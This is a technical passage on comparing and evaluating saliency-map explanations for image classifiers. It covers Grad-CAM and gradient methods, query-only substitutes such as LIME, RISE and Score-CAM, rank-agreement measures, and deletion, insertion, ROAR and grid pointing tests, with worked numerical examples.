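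The guarantees for Grad-CAM depend mostly on the network's final layers. On a standard ResNet, a map from the last convolutional layer divides the class score exactly among its cells. The remaining doubts concern the class score itself and the step from cells to pixels. On VGG-16, which Selvaraju and colleagues used for much of their original testing, no one has proved that either Grad-CAM or HiResCAM highlights only what the network used.

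## Comparing explanations when a model gives no gradients

Some classifiers don't let anyone run a backward pass. Calling them "black boxes" can be confusing because the term has two meanings. Wang and colleagues use it for a network too complex to read, whose gradients can still be computed as usual if its weights are available. Others use it for a model that can only be queried, such as a company's online classifier that takes a picture and returns only probabilities. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in this second sense and lists vanilla gradients and Grad-CAM among the methods that need access to the model's internals.

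Both methods therefore work on an unreadable network and neither works on a query-only model.

### Models with no useful gradient

Full access to a model doesn't help if its output is flat. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and returns the value stored at the end of the branch. Suppose a very small tree returns a probability of 0.9 if a certain pixel is brighter than 0.5, and 0.2 otherwise. When the pixel's value is 0.7, a tiny change doesn't affect the output, so the derivative is 0. At exactly 0.5, the output jumps and there is no derivative. The vanilla gradient map is therefore blank for almost every image, even though changing the pixel from 0.7 to 0 would lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.2.

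Models that combine many trees have the same problem. Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six explanation methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), but could not use the four gradient methods on random forests or gradient-boosted trees. Even a neural network is a step function to users who see only the predicted class.

### Why gradient maps are useful for comparison

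The vanilla gradient and Grad-CAM give every position a continuous score, so researchers can rank the positions and compare the ranking with one from a method that needs only queries. *Saliency Maps* makes the same point about the two families in general, since both give each pixel a relevance value. A method that returns only a set of pixels can only be compared much more crudely, because all the pixels in the set count equally.

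Vanilla gradients and Grad-CAM don't use random samples, so repeating the calculation gives the same map. Many query-only methods do use them, so running one twice on the same image shows how much of its disagreement with a gradient map could be due to chance.

The comparison requires a model that has gradients. To explain a query-only classifier, someone could first try a query-only method on an open network, compare the resulting maps with the network's gradient maps, and then use the method on the classifier.

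### Preparing the maps

Both maps should explain the same output of the same network for the same image and class. Gradient maps usually start from the class score, while query-only methods often use its probability, so the two maps could differ even if both methods worked perfectly.

Most query-only methods hide or change all three colours of a pixel together, so they give each pixel one score. Comparing a gradient map with these scores requires merging its three colour values at each pixel into one, using one of the rules given earlier.

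The maps being compared must also treat negative scores the same way. Occlusion gives negative scores to regions that count against the class, Grad-CAM sets such scores to zero, and the usual vanilla gradient map makes them positive. A region that strongly opposes the class would rank last in the occlusion map, tie for last in the Grad-CAM map and might rank first in the vanilla gradient map. Possible solutions are to leave out Grad-CAM's final ReLU or to set negative scores to zero in both maps being compared.

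When two maps differ in resolution, shrinking the finer one is better than enlarging the coarser one, because enlarging adds no information. For example, we can match a 14-by-14 Grad-CAM map of a 224-by-224 image by averaging the vanilla gradient map over squares of 16 by 16 pixels. As when merging colours, the result depends on whether we drop the signs before or after averaging.

Irregular regions can differ in size, so summing their pixel scores can rank them differently from averaging. Suppose one region has 1,000 pixels that each score 0.2 and another has 100 pixels that each score 0.5. The first has the larger sum (200 against 50) but the smaller average. The sum better matches a method that hides a whole region at once, because hiding a large region can have a large effect even if no single pixel in it matters much.

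Scale is the easiest difference to deal with. Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 24 said the raw values of different methods aren't directly comparable. Rescaling both maps to run from 0 to 1 gives them the same range, but their values still mean different things. Rank correlation avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the values.

### A worked comparison

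Suppose a gradient method and a query-only method score the same four regions:

| Region | Gradient method | Rank | Query-only method | Rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0.4 | 3 | 0.3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 0.1 | 4 | 0.2 | 3 | 1 |

When there are no ties, the Spearman rank correlation of $n$ regions is

$$1 - \frac{6 \times \text{sum of squared differences}}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{4 \times 15} = 0.4$$

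Another common measure is top-k overlap, the share of the $k$ highest-ranked regions that two maps have in common. Krishna and colleagues call it feature agreement. A ranks first in both maps, so the overlap is 1 for $k = 1$. The top two regions are A and B in one map and A and C in the other, so the overlap is 0.5 for $k = 2$. Krishna and colleagues also count the pairs of regions that both methods put in the same order. Here that is four of the six pairs, because the order of B and C differs between the maps, as does the order of B and D.

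None of these results is strong evidence of agreement. Two random rankings of four regions would also share half of their top two on average, and 9 of the 24 possible orders have a correlation of 0.4 or more with the first map. In general, random rankings of $n$ regions have an expected top-k overlap of $k/n$. In one test, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of only seven features, where random rankings would have an expected overlap of 0.71.

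Very coarse maps make this problem worse. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) applied Grad-CAM to a network whose last feature maps have 2 by 2 cells, so a comparison at that resolution would involve just four values.

### What the substitutes need

Several methods can produce scores without gradients, but they differ in how much access they need:

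| Method | Access | Runs of the model for one map |
|---|---|---|
| Finite differences | Outputs | 150,529 for a 224-by-224 colour image |
| Random noise | Outputs | Depends on the noise and the number of inputs |
| LIME | Outputs | 100 to 3,000 in Krishna and colleagues' main tests |
| RISE | Outputs | Usually thousands |
| Greedy search | Outputs | 2,080 for 64 regions |
| Student model | Outputs, to train the student | None once the student is trained |
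| Score-CAM | Outputs and feature maps | One per feature map |
| Ablation-CAM | Feature maps, and a way to change them | One partial run per feature map |

Greedy search, which Gu and colleagues build on, uncovers an image one region at a time, each time choosing the region that raises the model's output most. With 64 regions, it tests 64 candidates in the first round, 63 in the second and so on, for a total of 2,080 tests. The result is a ranking of the regions, which is enough to compute a rank correlation.

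### Finite differences

The most direct substitute is to nudge each input and measure the slope. If $h$ is a small change to input $i$ alone, the estimate is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x \text{ with } h \text{ added to } x_i) - f(x)}{h}$$

For a 224-by-224 colour image, this takes 150,528 queries in addition to the one for the original image. Brightening whole squares of 16 by 16 pixels instead takes 196 extra queries, and each result is the sum of the signed derivatives in that square.

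A query-only model rarely returns the class score, and its probabilities are not enough to recover it, because adding the same number to every score leaves them unchanged. They do reveal the difference between two scores:

$$\ln \frac{P_a}{P_b} = S_a - S_b$$

Finite differences of this logarithm therefore approximate the gradient of the score difference, which shows what favours one class over the other.

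Rounding can hide the effect of a nudge. If the slope is 0.02 and the nudge is 0.01, the output changes by 0.0002, which usually disappears when the service rounds to three decimal places. Larger nudges avoid this but no longer measure the slope at the original image. Finite differences also don't help with a decision tree, because they give the same zeros as the derivative unless a nudge crosses a threshold.

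### Random noise, and when LIME agrees with SmoothGrad

Adding noise to all the inputs at once can reveal effects that small nudges miss. The procedure is to query the model on many noisy copies of the image and check whether the output tends to be higher when a given pixel is brighter. With independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the score of pixel $i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a_i, f(a))}{\sigma^2}$$

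where $a$ is a noisy copy and cov is the covariance.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that this formula describes both SmoothGrad and a simplified version of LIME. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at noisy copies of the image. The simplified LIME fits a linear model to the outputs for the noisy copies and uses that model's weights as scores. The two methods give the same scores if they use the same normally distributed noise and an unlimited number of samples. The simplified LIME gives every sample equal weight and drops the penalty that standard LIME uses to keep explanations simple, so the theorem doesn't cover LIME as most people run it.

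The equality also requires a function without jumps, although the theorem is stated for any function. In the decision tree above, the pixel has a value of 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5. SmoothGrad returns 0 because every derivative it averages is zero. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the covariance formula gives about 0.85, because some noisy copies fall below the threshold and get the lower output. The query-only method therefore has an advantage for models made of trees.

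The number of samples is a bigger problem for images. In Agarwal and colleagues' bounds, the number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy with d inputs grows with log d for SmoothGrad and with d log d for the simplified LIME. With a 5% allowed chance of failure and everything else fixed, going from 15 inputs to 150,528 multiplies the SmoothGrad bound by about 2.6 and the LIME bound by about 26,000. The bounds differ because each gradient contains a slope for every input, while each query returns a single number. A linear model with 150,528 weights and a constant also needs at least 150,529 outputs to determine its weights uniquely, which is no fewer than finite differences need.

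In experiments, the two methods gave similar results after about 100 samples. The datasets had only 2, 11 and 15 inputs, and the networks had 10 units in each hidden layer. The experiments support the theorem, but they don't show that 100 samples would be enough for the pixels of a photograph.

### LIME and RISE

Scoring regions instead of pixels reduces the number of queries. LIME divides an image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It hides random combinations of them, queries the model on each altered image, and fits a linear model that predicts the output based on which superpixels were visible. Altered images closer to the original count more in the fit. Each superpixel's weight in the linear model is its score.

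RISE covers the image with random masks and scores each pixel by the model's average output over the masks that left it visible. The masks don't follow the outlines of objects, so RISE doesn't depend on a good division into superpixels.

Two small examples with regions A and B show how the scores differ. In the first, each region adds a fixed amount to the output. In the second, the model needs to see both regions:

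| | Independent regions | Regions that work together |
|---|---|---|
| Output with A and B visible | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Output with only A visible | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Output with only B visible | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Output with neither visible | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Occlusion scores for A and B | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.7 |
| LIME scores, with equal weighting | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| RISE scores | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.55, 0.55 |

Occlusion and LIME agree when the regions are independent. When the regions work together, hiding A alone lowers the output by 0.7, but LIME's linear model averages this with the drop of 0.1 from hiding A when B is already hidden. Giving more weight to pictures near the original would bring LIME's scores closer to 0.7. RISE's scores include a constant, so a region with no effect would get the average output rather than 0. The constant changes the sizes of the scores but not their order.

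All these methods have to fill the hidden regions with something. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) points out that the choice of fill and masks can substantially affect the explanation.

### Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM replace Grad-CAM's averaged gradients with weights computed from extra forward passes. They suit someone who can read a network's feature maps but can't run a backward pass, for example because the software only supports prediction.

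Score-CAM enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, scales its values to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the image by it. The masked image keeps the parts where the feature map was active and darkens the rest. The network's output for the chosen class on the masked image determines the feature map's weight.

Ablation-CAM sets one feature map at a time to zero, runs the remaining layers, and divides the fall in the class score by the original score to get that feature map's weight. In the earlier CAM example, the feature maps had means of 1.5 and 1, the class weights were 1.6 and −0.8, and the score was 1.6. Without the first feature map, the score falls by 2.4 to −0.8, so the weight is 2.4 / 1.6 = 1.5. Without the second, it rises by 0.8, so the weight is −0.5. Grad-CAM's weights were 0.4 and −0.2. The proportions differ because Ablation-CAM's weights also depend on how active each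 feature map is. The finished heatmaps are the same in this example because the two feature maps are never active in the same cell.

Setting a feature map to zero is easier to justify than blackening part of a photograph. Khadka and colleagues argue that zero is a natural value for a missing feature because the network produces it when a filter doesn't respond. Their method, DD-CAM, switches off groups of feature maps to find a small set that preserves the prediction, then builds a heatmap from that set alone.

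The amount of computation depends on the number of feature maps. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512, so Score-CAM runs the whole network 512 times to produce one saliency map, while Ablation-CAM repeats only the layers after the feature maps.

### A smooth substitute for the classifier

Another approach is to train a differentiable model, often called a student, to imitate the original and then differentiate the student. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) did this in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, several years before Simonyan and colleagues computed vanilla gradients for deep networks. The 2009 method needs only the classifier's labels, so it works even if the classifier has no probabilities or derivatives.

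They collected examples with the classifier's own labels and estimated the probability of class $c$ at a point $x$ from the labels nearby:

$$\hat{p}(c \mid x) = \frac{\text{sum of } k(x - x_i) \text{ over examples labelled } c}{\text{sum of } k(x - x_i) \text{ over all examples}}$$

Here $k$ is a bell-shaped function that gives nearby examples more weight than distant ones. The resulting estimate, called a Parzen window estimate, changes smoothly with $x$, so it has a gradient everywhere. Baehrens and colleagues set the width of the bell so that the substitute's labels match the classifier's as often as possible.

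One test used a support vector machine, an older kind of model that separates classes with a boundary, to classify 16-by-16-pixel images of handwritten twos and eights. The substitute disagreed with it on only 2 of the 100 test images. For some twos, the gradient highlighted the missing strokes that would complete an eight. In another test, on a nearest-neighbour classifier of iris flowers, the gradients picked out petal length and width as the most important measurements.

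The width affects the gradient even when the predicted labels stay the same. For example, four points might lie on a line, with label 0 at 0.2 and 0.4 and label 1 at 0.6 and 0.8. The slope of the probability of label 1 at 0.6 is about 1.7 with a width of 0.2 and about 2.1 with a width of 0.1, though both substitutes reproduce all four labels. The slopes therefore depend partly on the choice of substitute, since the classifier gives only a 0 or a 1.

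Baehrens and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient can also be zero where it would be most useful. In the middle of a cluster of examples with the same label, the estimated probability can be at its maximum, so it has no slope in any direction. A wider bell can help at points not too far from the class boundary.

### A student's map explains the student

The same approach could use a neural network as the student. A researcher could query the closed classifier on many pictures, train a CNN on its answers, and make vanilla gradient or Grad-CAM maps for the CNN. These maps would be correct for the CNN, but the original classifier might work differently.

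A student can give the same answers as the original model for different reasons. In the earlier example of polar bears and snow, the student could learn to detect snow while the original detects bears. Baehrens and colleagues note that their method gives identical explanations for any two classifiers that assign the same labels. They consider this reasonable because they want to explain the labels, but it means the method can't distinguish a snow detector from a bear detector without pictures on which the two disagree.

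Matching gradients is also harder than matching outputs. A student whose output is always within 0.001 of the original's can still have completely different gradients, for example if the two outputs differ by a small, high-frequency wave. Training on the original's outputs doesn't prevent this between the training pictures.

*Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) shows that models can agree closely on outputs while their explanations differ widely. It compared a small CNN, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, all trained to diagnose lung cancer. The correlations were 0.99 or higher between their predicted probabilities, but only 0.22 to 0.25 between their LIME scores. None of these networks was a student trained to copy another, and noise in LIME probably accounts for some of the gap. Accurate networks also give similar probabilities because they are right, so the high correlation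 is weak evidence of how they work.

The choice of student architecture can also change the heatmap. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compared networks trained to predict people's judgments of whether images were authentic. On average, rank correlations between Grad-CAM maps were low to moderate across architectures, and much higher within one architecture. Two teams that imitated the same closed classifier with different CNNs might therefore publish different heatmaps for it. Training several students and comparing their maps would at least reveal this problem.

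### How often methods disagree

Explanation methods often disagree even when they explain the same model. In Krishna and colleagues' interviews, 22 of the 25 data scientists said they almost always use more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They worried most about differences in the top features, the order of those features, and whether a feature counted for or against the prediction.

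Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement among LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates SHAP scores from queries), the vanilla gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. On a small dataset about criminal defendants, the vanilla gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, as did gradient times input with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. We should expect this because the first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

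For images, Krishna and colleagues used 1,449 photographs and a ResNet-18. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. LIME and KernelSHAP scored large regions taken from hand-drawn outlines, and both fit linear models to the outputs for hidden regions, so their rankings had little room to differ. The gradient methods scored individual pixels, where noise has far more effect. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the units may explain the difference, so the result doesn't show that query-only methods are more consistent than gradient methods. The experiment didn't include Grad-CAM, and it compared the query-only methods only with each other.

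*Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026), a pilot study, compared Grad-CAM with the query-only methods LIME and SHAP on blood-smear images. It turned each map into a highlighted region and measured the agreement between two methods by dividing the area their regions share by the total area they cover. The average across pairs of methods was 0.58, with 0.63 for Grad-CAM and LIME and 0.54 for LIME and SHAP. For two regions of equal size, 0.58 means that they share about 73% of their area. In one image, Grad-CAM highlighted a staining artefact at the edge, LIME highlighted the parasite and SHAP had no clear focus. The value for that image was 0.29, low enough for the study's procedure to send the prediction to a person for review.

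Methods that share most of their steps tend to agree more. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), another malaria study, found that for one of the networks, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM agreed at the centre of the parasite and differed mainly near its outer boundary.

There is no agreed way to resolve disagreements between explanations. In a separate survey by Krishna and colleagues, 14 people had met the problem at work. Half of them relied on personal rules, such as picking a favourite method, and about a third had no way to decide. Only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. The sample is tiny, but the answers are consistent with the lack of an agreed test.

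### What agreement with a gradient map can establish

If a query-only method ranks the parts of an image in nearly the same order as a gradient map on an open network, then it can recover that ranking from outputs alone, at least for that network and those images. This is useful evidence for someone who plans to use the method on a similar closed model, but it doesn't show that either map is faithful.

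Two maps can agree because they are wrong in the same way. In the experiment with a blind strip at the bottom of the image, Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM all highlighted an animal that couldn't affect the network's output. Agreement between Grad-CAM and occlusion is better evidence, because occlusion changes the image and doesn't use feature maps.

Agreement can also come from the general shape of the maps. Smooth maps with a bright centre will correlate on most photographs, whatever the network uses. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* suggests that the smoothness of Grad-CAM maps may raise their agreement scores. A simple check is to compare one method's map of an image with the other method's map of a different image. Only agreement above the level found for these mismatched pairs is informative about the particular image.

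Developers can train a network to make explanations agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats disagreement between explanation methods as something to control during training. Such a network may be easier to explain, but the explanations agree partly because the network was trained to make them agree, so high agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

Disagreement between explanations is just as hard to interpret. In the three-pixel network, the derivatives and the drops in score from removing each pixel are exactly right, yet the rank correlation between them is only 0.5. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. That is true of derivatives and removals, but a map that highlights a region that can't affect the network's output is wrong under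 any reasonable definition.

A low correlation with Grad-CAM shouldn't count heavily against a query-only method either. Grad-CAM's correlation with occlusion was only 0.254 in the original classification test. Jia and colleagues found that RISE did much better than Grad-CAM at choosing which parts of a silicon-wafer image to delete. On three networks, the area under the curve of the remaining probability (lower is better) was about 0.1 for RISE and 0.43 to 0.53 for Grad-CAM. The test favours RISE because RISE also works by hiding parts of the image, but it shows that a query-only map can differ from a Grad-CAM map and still predict the model's behaviour better.

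The most direct way to test a saliency map for a closed model is to hide the regions the map ranks highest and see whether the model's output falls further than it does when hiding random regions. This test needs query access but no gradients, and it works for a map from any source, including a student model.

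## Removal tests and user studies, 2018 to 2026

In 2018, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced RISE and two now-standard measures, deletion and insertion, which build on the idea of hiding a map's highest-ranked regions. Most recent comparisons of Grad-CAM with other methods use these measures or variants of them. User studies instead test whether a map helps people predict what a classifier will do.

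### Deletion and insertion curves

In the deletion test, a program ranks the pixels by saliency and records the probability of the predicted class for the original image. It then replaces the top few per cent of the pixels with a fill value such as black, runs the classifier again and records the new probability of that class. It repeats this down the ranking until no original pixels remain. The deletion curve plots the probability against the share of pixels removed. If the highest-ranked pixels are the ones the classifier depends on, the probability falls early and the area under the curve is small.

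Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. A good ranking raises the probability early, so the area under the probability curve is large.

Suppose a picture has four equal regions. The classifier gives a blank image a probability of 0.1. Region A adds 0.5 to this, B adds 0.2, C adds 0.1 and D adds nothing. The table shows the probability after each step:

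| Regions deleted or inserted | None | One | Two | Three | Four | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion in the order A, B, C, D | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Insertion in the order A, B, C, D | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Deletion in the order D, C, B, A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.70 |

Inserting A first and deleting D first give the same area because the classifier receives the same five pictures in the opposite order. Whenever both tests use the same fill, a map's insertion area equals the deletion area of the same map with its ranking reversed. If a map's deletion and insertion areas are nearly equal, its ranking scores about the same on these tests as the reverse ranking.

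The deletion and insertion tests can disagree when a picture contains the same evidence twice. If either of a cat's eyes is enough for the classifier to answer "cat", deleting one eye hardly lowers the probability, but inserting one eye restores it. This may be why Grad-CAM did worse than a random order on deletion but slightly better on insertion when Mandal and colleagues tested it on their plant-disease classifier.

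The deletion area also depends on the classifier. If a network still gives the class a high probability when most of the image is blank, the area is large for every map, so a map's area has to be compared with the area from deleting pixels in random order. Shahid and Mehboob (2026), in *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?*, used a variant of deletion on a network that detects deepfaked faces with 97.31% accuracy. They replaced the highest-scored 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of each image's pixels with the image's mean colour, and averaged the ten drops in the probability of "fake". For Grad-CAM, the mean drop was only 0.069, with a standard deviation of 0.308.

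The average looks poor partly because it includes real faces. An accurate network gives these a probability of "fake" close to zero, which leaves little room for a drop. Shahid and Mehboob also trained versions of the network across five simulated organisations without pooling the organisations' data, and these versions scored between −0.010 and 0.166. The differences might come from the quality of the maps or from how each network reacts to blank patches. Blanking patches in a random order for each network would help to separate the two causes.

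### Images unlike the training data

The main objection to both tests is that a half-blackened photograph is unlike any image the network was trained on. The probability may fall because the evidence is gone, or because the black patches add edges and textures that disrupt the classification. We can judge the map only by the first kind of fall.

*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* reports results that suggest this effect can be large. In a test on 200 photographs of hand signs, a random order of pixels had a deletion area of 0.211 and an insertion area of 0.605. A random order is still random when reversed, so the two areas should have been about the same if both tests had used the same fill. The gap suggests that the tests filled in the missing pixels differently, and that one fill ruined the prediction much faster than the other.

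Jia and colleagues changed the fill on purpose. Their networks sort images of silicon wafers, 64 pixels on a side, into nine classes such as "scratch" and "edge ring". Each pixel shows a chip that passed, a chip that failed, or the background. They ran deletion on 198 images twice, with the same Grad-CAM maps, setting the removed pixels to zero the first time and blurring them the second. Two of the networks below are CNNs, and Swin-Tiny is a transformer that keeps its features on a grid. The deletion areas, for which lower is better, were:

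| Network | Set to zero | Blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Tiny | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet-18 with added attention modules | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.544 | 0.681 |

Swin-Tiny went from the best score to the worst, although neither the networks nor the maps had changed. Jia and colleagues prefer zero because it is the background value in these images, so setting a pixel to zero removes a chip. Blurring a compact defect may leave a smear that the network still recognises. This is a good argument for wafers, but photographs have no equivalent background value.

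Comparing deletion with insertion is more damaging to Grad-CAM than either choice of fill. Averaged over three trained copies of each network, with zeros as the fill, DenseNet-121 had a deletion area of 0.525 and an insertion area of 0.511. Leaving ties aside, reversing the rankings in its maps would have given slightly better scores. The maps also barely depended on the image. For the ResNet, a bright blob filled the upper-left corner for all nine classes, while for DenseNet-121 it was usually in one of the lower corners. The rank correlation between the maps and the positions of the defects was 0.037 for the ResNet and 0.015 for DenseNet-121, even though both networks had a balanced accuracy of about 90%.

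A likely cause is the small size of the images. CNNs like these shrink a 64-pixel image to very few cells by the last layer, and each cell can respond to most or all of the wafer. A bright cell therefore does little to locate the evidence.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, answered the objection about unfamiliar images with a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

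1. Make a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of the pixels in each image with a fixed uninformative value.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The new network was trained on images with filled-in pixels, so such pixels no longer fall outside its training data. If its accuracy is still low, the removed pixels must have held information that the rest of the image lacks.

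Removing the pixels with the largest vanilla gradients did no more harm to the retrained networks than removing random pixels. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation also failed to beat random removal. Only some methods that combine the maps of many noisy copies of an image did better, such as a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging them.

The usual objection to ROAR is that it tests a retrained network, not the one that the map explains. Suppose two pixels always have the same value in a dataset, and a classifier uses only the first. A correct map gives all the importance to that pixel. But after it is removed, a new network can learn to use the second pixel and be just as accurate, so ROAR gives the correct map the worst possible score. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are often nearly identical, so this situation is common.

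The shape of the removed area can also reveal the image's class to the retrained network. If a map outlines a bird perfectly, step 2 leaves a bird-shaped patch of a single colour, and the network can learn to recognise the silhouette.

ROAR measures how much information about the labels the removed pixels held, not whether the original network used those pixels. Hooker and colleagues' result is strong evidence against using vanilla gradients to find the most informative pixels in a dataset, but much weaker evidence that the gradients are a poor description of the network they came from.

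### Grids of photographs

In 2022, Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, avoided removing anything. They built on an existing test, the grid pointing game, which joins four photographs of different classes into a 2-by-2 grid and makes a map for one of the classes. The score is the share of positive saliency that falls on the right photograph:

$$L = \frac{\text{positive saliency in the right photograph}}{\text{positive saliency in the whole grid}}$$

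A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25. The grid uses only photographs that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence when each is shown alone, which should keep evidence for one class out of the other photographs but doesn't always. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, the fur of one dog may raise the score of the other breed, so a map that highlights both dogs could be correct.

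Rao and colleagues' stricter version, DiFull, passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives each one its own final classification step. No pixel outside a photograph can affect that photograph's class score, so any saliency outside it is an error. They also put photographs of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners of the grid, to catch methods that highlight everything typical of a class whether or not the network used it. In a milder version, DiPart, the convolutional layers process the whole grid, but each classification step uses only the feature-map cells that correspond to its own photograph, so some information can still cross the borders.

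The vanilla gradient always passes DiFull because the derivative for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. All of its saliency therefore falls on the correct photograph, however noisy the map is within it. Grad-CAM can highlight disconnected pixels, as it did in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' experiment with a blind strip, because a filter that responds to a dog at the top left also responds to the dog at the bottom right.

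Rao and colleagues also objected to how most studies compare methods. Grad-CAM usually explains only the layers after the last convolution, while the vanilla gradient explains the whole network, which is much harder. So they computed every method at three depths (the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer) in VGG-11 and ResNet-18, treating any earlier layers as preprocessing. They made 2,000 maps per method in each setting. The differences between some methods essentially disappeared when they were compared at the same layer. Smoothing the maps also greatly improved localisation for some methods, including integrated gradients, although the benefit depended on the architecture.

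These findings make older comparisons harder to interpret. When Grad-CAM locates objects better than a pixel-level method, some of its advantage may come from using a later layer and a coarser grid rather than from its formula.

### Grad-CAM++

Grad-CAM++ appeared in 2017, soon after Grad-CAM, and changes only the weights of the feature maps. Its aim is to stop small objects from fading when a picture contains several objects of the same class. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the whole feature map, so a filter that matters in only one small area gets a low weight. Grad-CAM++ ignores negative gradients and adds up the positive ones, after scaling each according to higher-order derivatives. In its usual form, for a network whose later layers contain only ReLUs and weighted sums, the weight of a feature map is proportional to

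$$\sum_{i,j} \frac{g_{ij}}{2 + g_{ij} T}$$

where the sum covers the positions with a positive gradient $g_{ij}$, and $T$ is the total of the feature map's values.

Suppose each feature map has four cells. A large dog produces a value of 1 in three cells of one map, and a small dog produces a value of 1 in one cell of another. The gradient is 1 in the active cells and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's weights are 3/4 and 1/4, so the small dog is a third as bright as the large one. Grad-CAM++'s weights are 3 × 1/(2 + 3) = 0.6 and 1/(2 + 1) = 0.33, so the small dog is more than half as bright.

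Recent tests give little reason to prefer Grad-CAM++ for faithfulness. The sign-language study compared the two methods on a small CNN that recognises 38 hand signs:

| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Average drop (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.71% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.40% |
| Random order | 0.211 | 0.605 | – |

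The average drop is the fall in the predicted probability when the photograph is multiplied by the map, which darkens the areas the map ranks low. The Grad-CAM++ maps were sharper and stayed close to the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and some of its surroundings. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* concludes that the network uses evidence from the whole hand, so the sharper map leaves out some of the evidence the network uses.

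The deletion and insertion areas support this conclusion because they depend only on the order of the pixels. The average drop is weaker support, because a compact map blacks out more of the photograph than a broad one and would probably cause a bigger drop even if its ranking were just as good.

The study also made two Grad-CAM maps for each of five misclassified photographs, one for the correct sign and one for the sign the network chose. Both maps highlighted the same hand every time. A grid of 14 by 14 cells is too coarse to show why the network confused two signs that differ by the bend of one finger.

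### Comparisons across CNNs

Khadka and colleagues' DD-CAM method finds a small set of feature maps that preserves the prediction. Their evaluation is one of the broader recent comparisons, covering 2,000 ImageNet photographs, eight networks and eight CAM-family methods. The main score combines the average drop with measures of consistency and of how little of the image the map highlights. A perfect score is 1.

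| Networks | DD-CAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0, Inception v3 | 0.809 | 0.801 | 0.773 | 0.794 |
| VGG-11, VGG-16, VGG-19 | 0.787 | 0.744 | 0.730 | 0.774 |
| Vision transformers ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 | 0.799 | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.810 |

On the CNNs that end in global average pooling and a single layer, Grad-CAM scores almost as well as DD-CAM and runs about 64 times as fast. This fits the proofs that Grad-CAM divides the class score correctly on such networks. DD-CAM's lead in quality is wider on the VGG networks, where no such proof applies. However, the evaluation score partly rewards small highlights, which DD-CAM is designed to produce.

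Khadka and colleagues also compared the maps with radiologists' boxes on 1,000 chest X-rays. The average overlap was 0.263 for DD-CAM and 0.060 for Grad-CAM. The network was a DenseNet-121, which normally ends in global average pooling. Its Grad-CAM maps should therefore show fairly accurately which cells raised the class score, and their low overlap may mean the network relied on something outside the boxes.

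In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) tested whether better-trained networks get more faithful maps. They trained VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny from scratch on each of three sets of 80 ImageNet classes. They saved ten stages of each training run, for a total of 90 model states with accuracies from about 10% to 80%. For each state, they removed features and measured how well the features' Grad-CAM scores correlated with the resulting change in the prediction.

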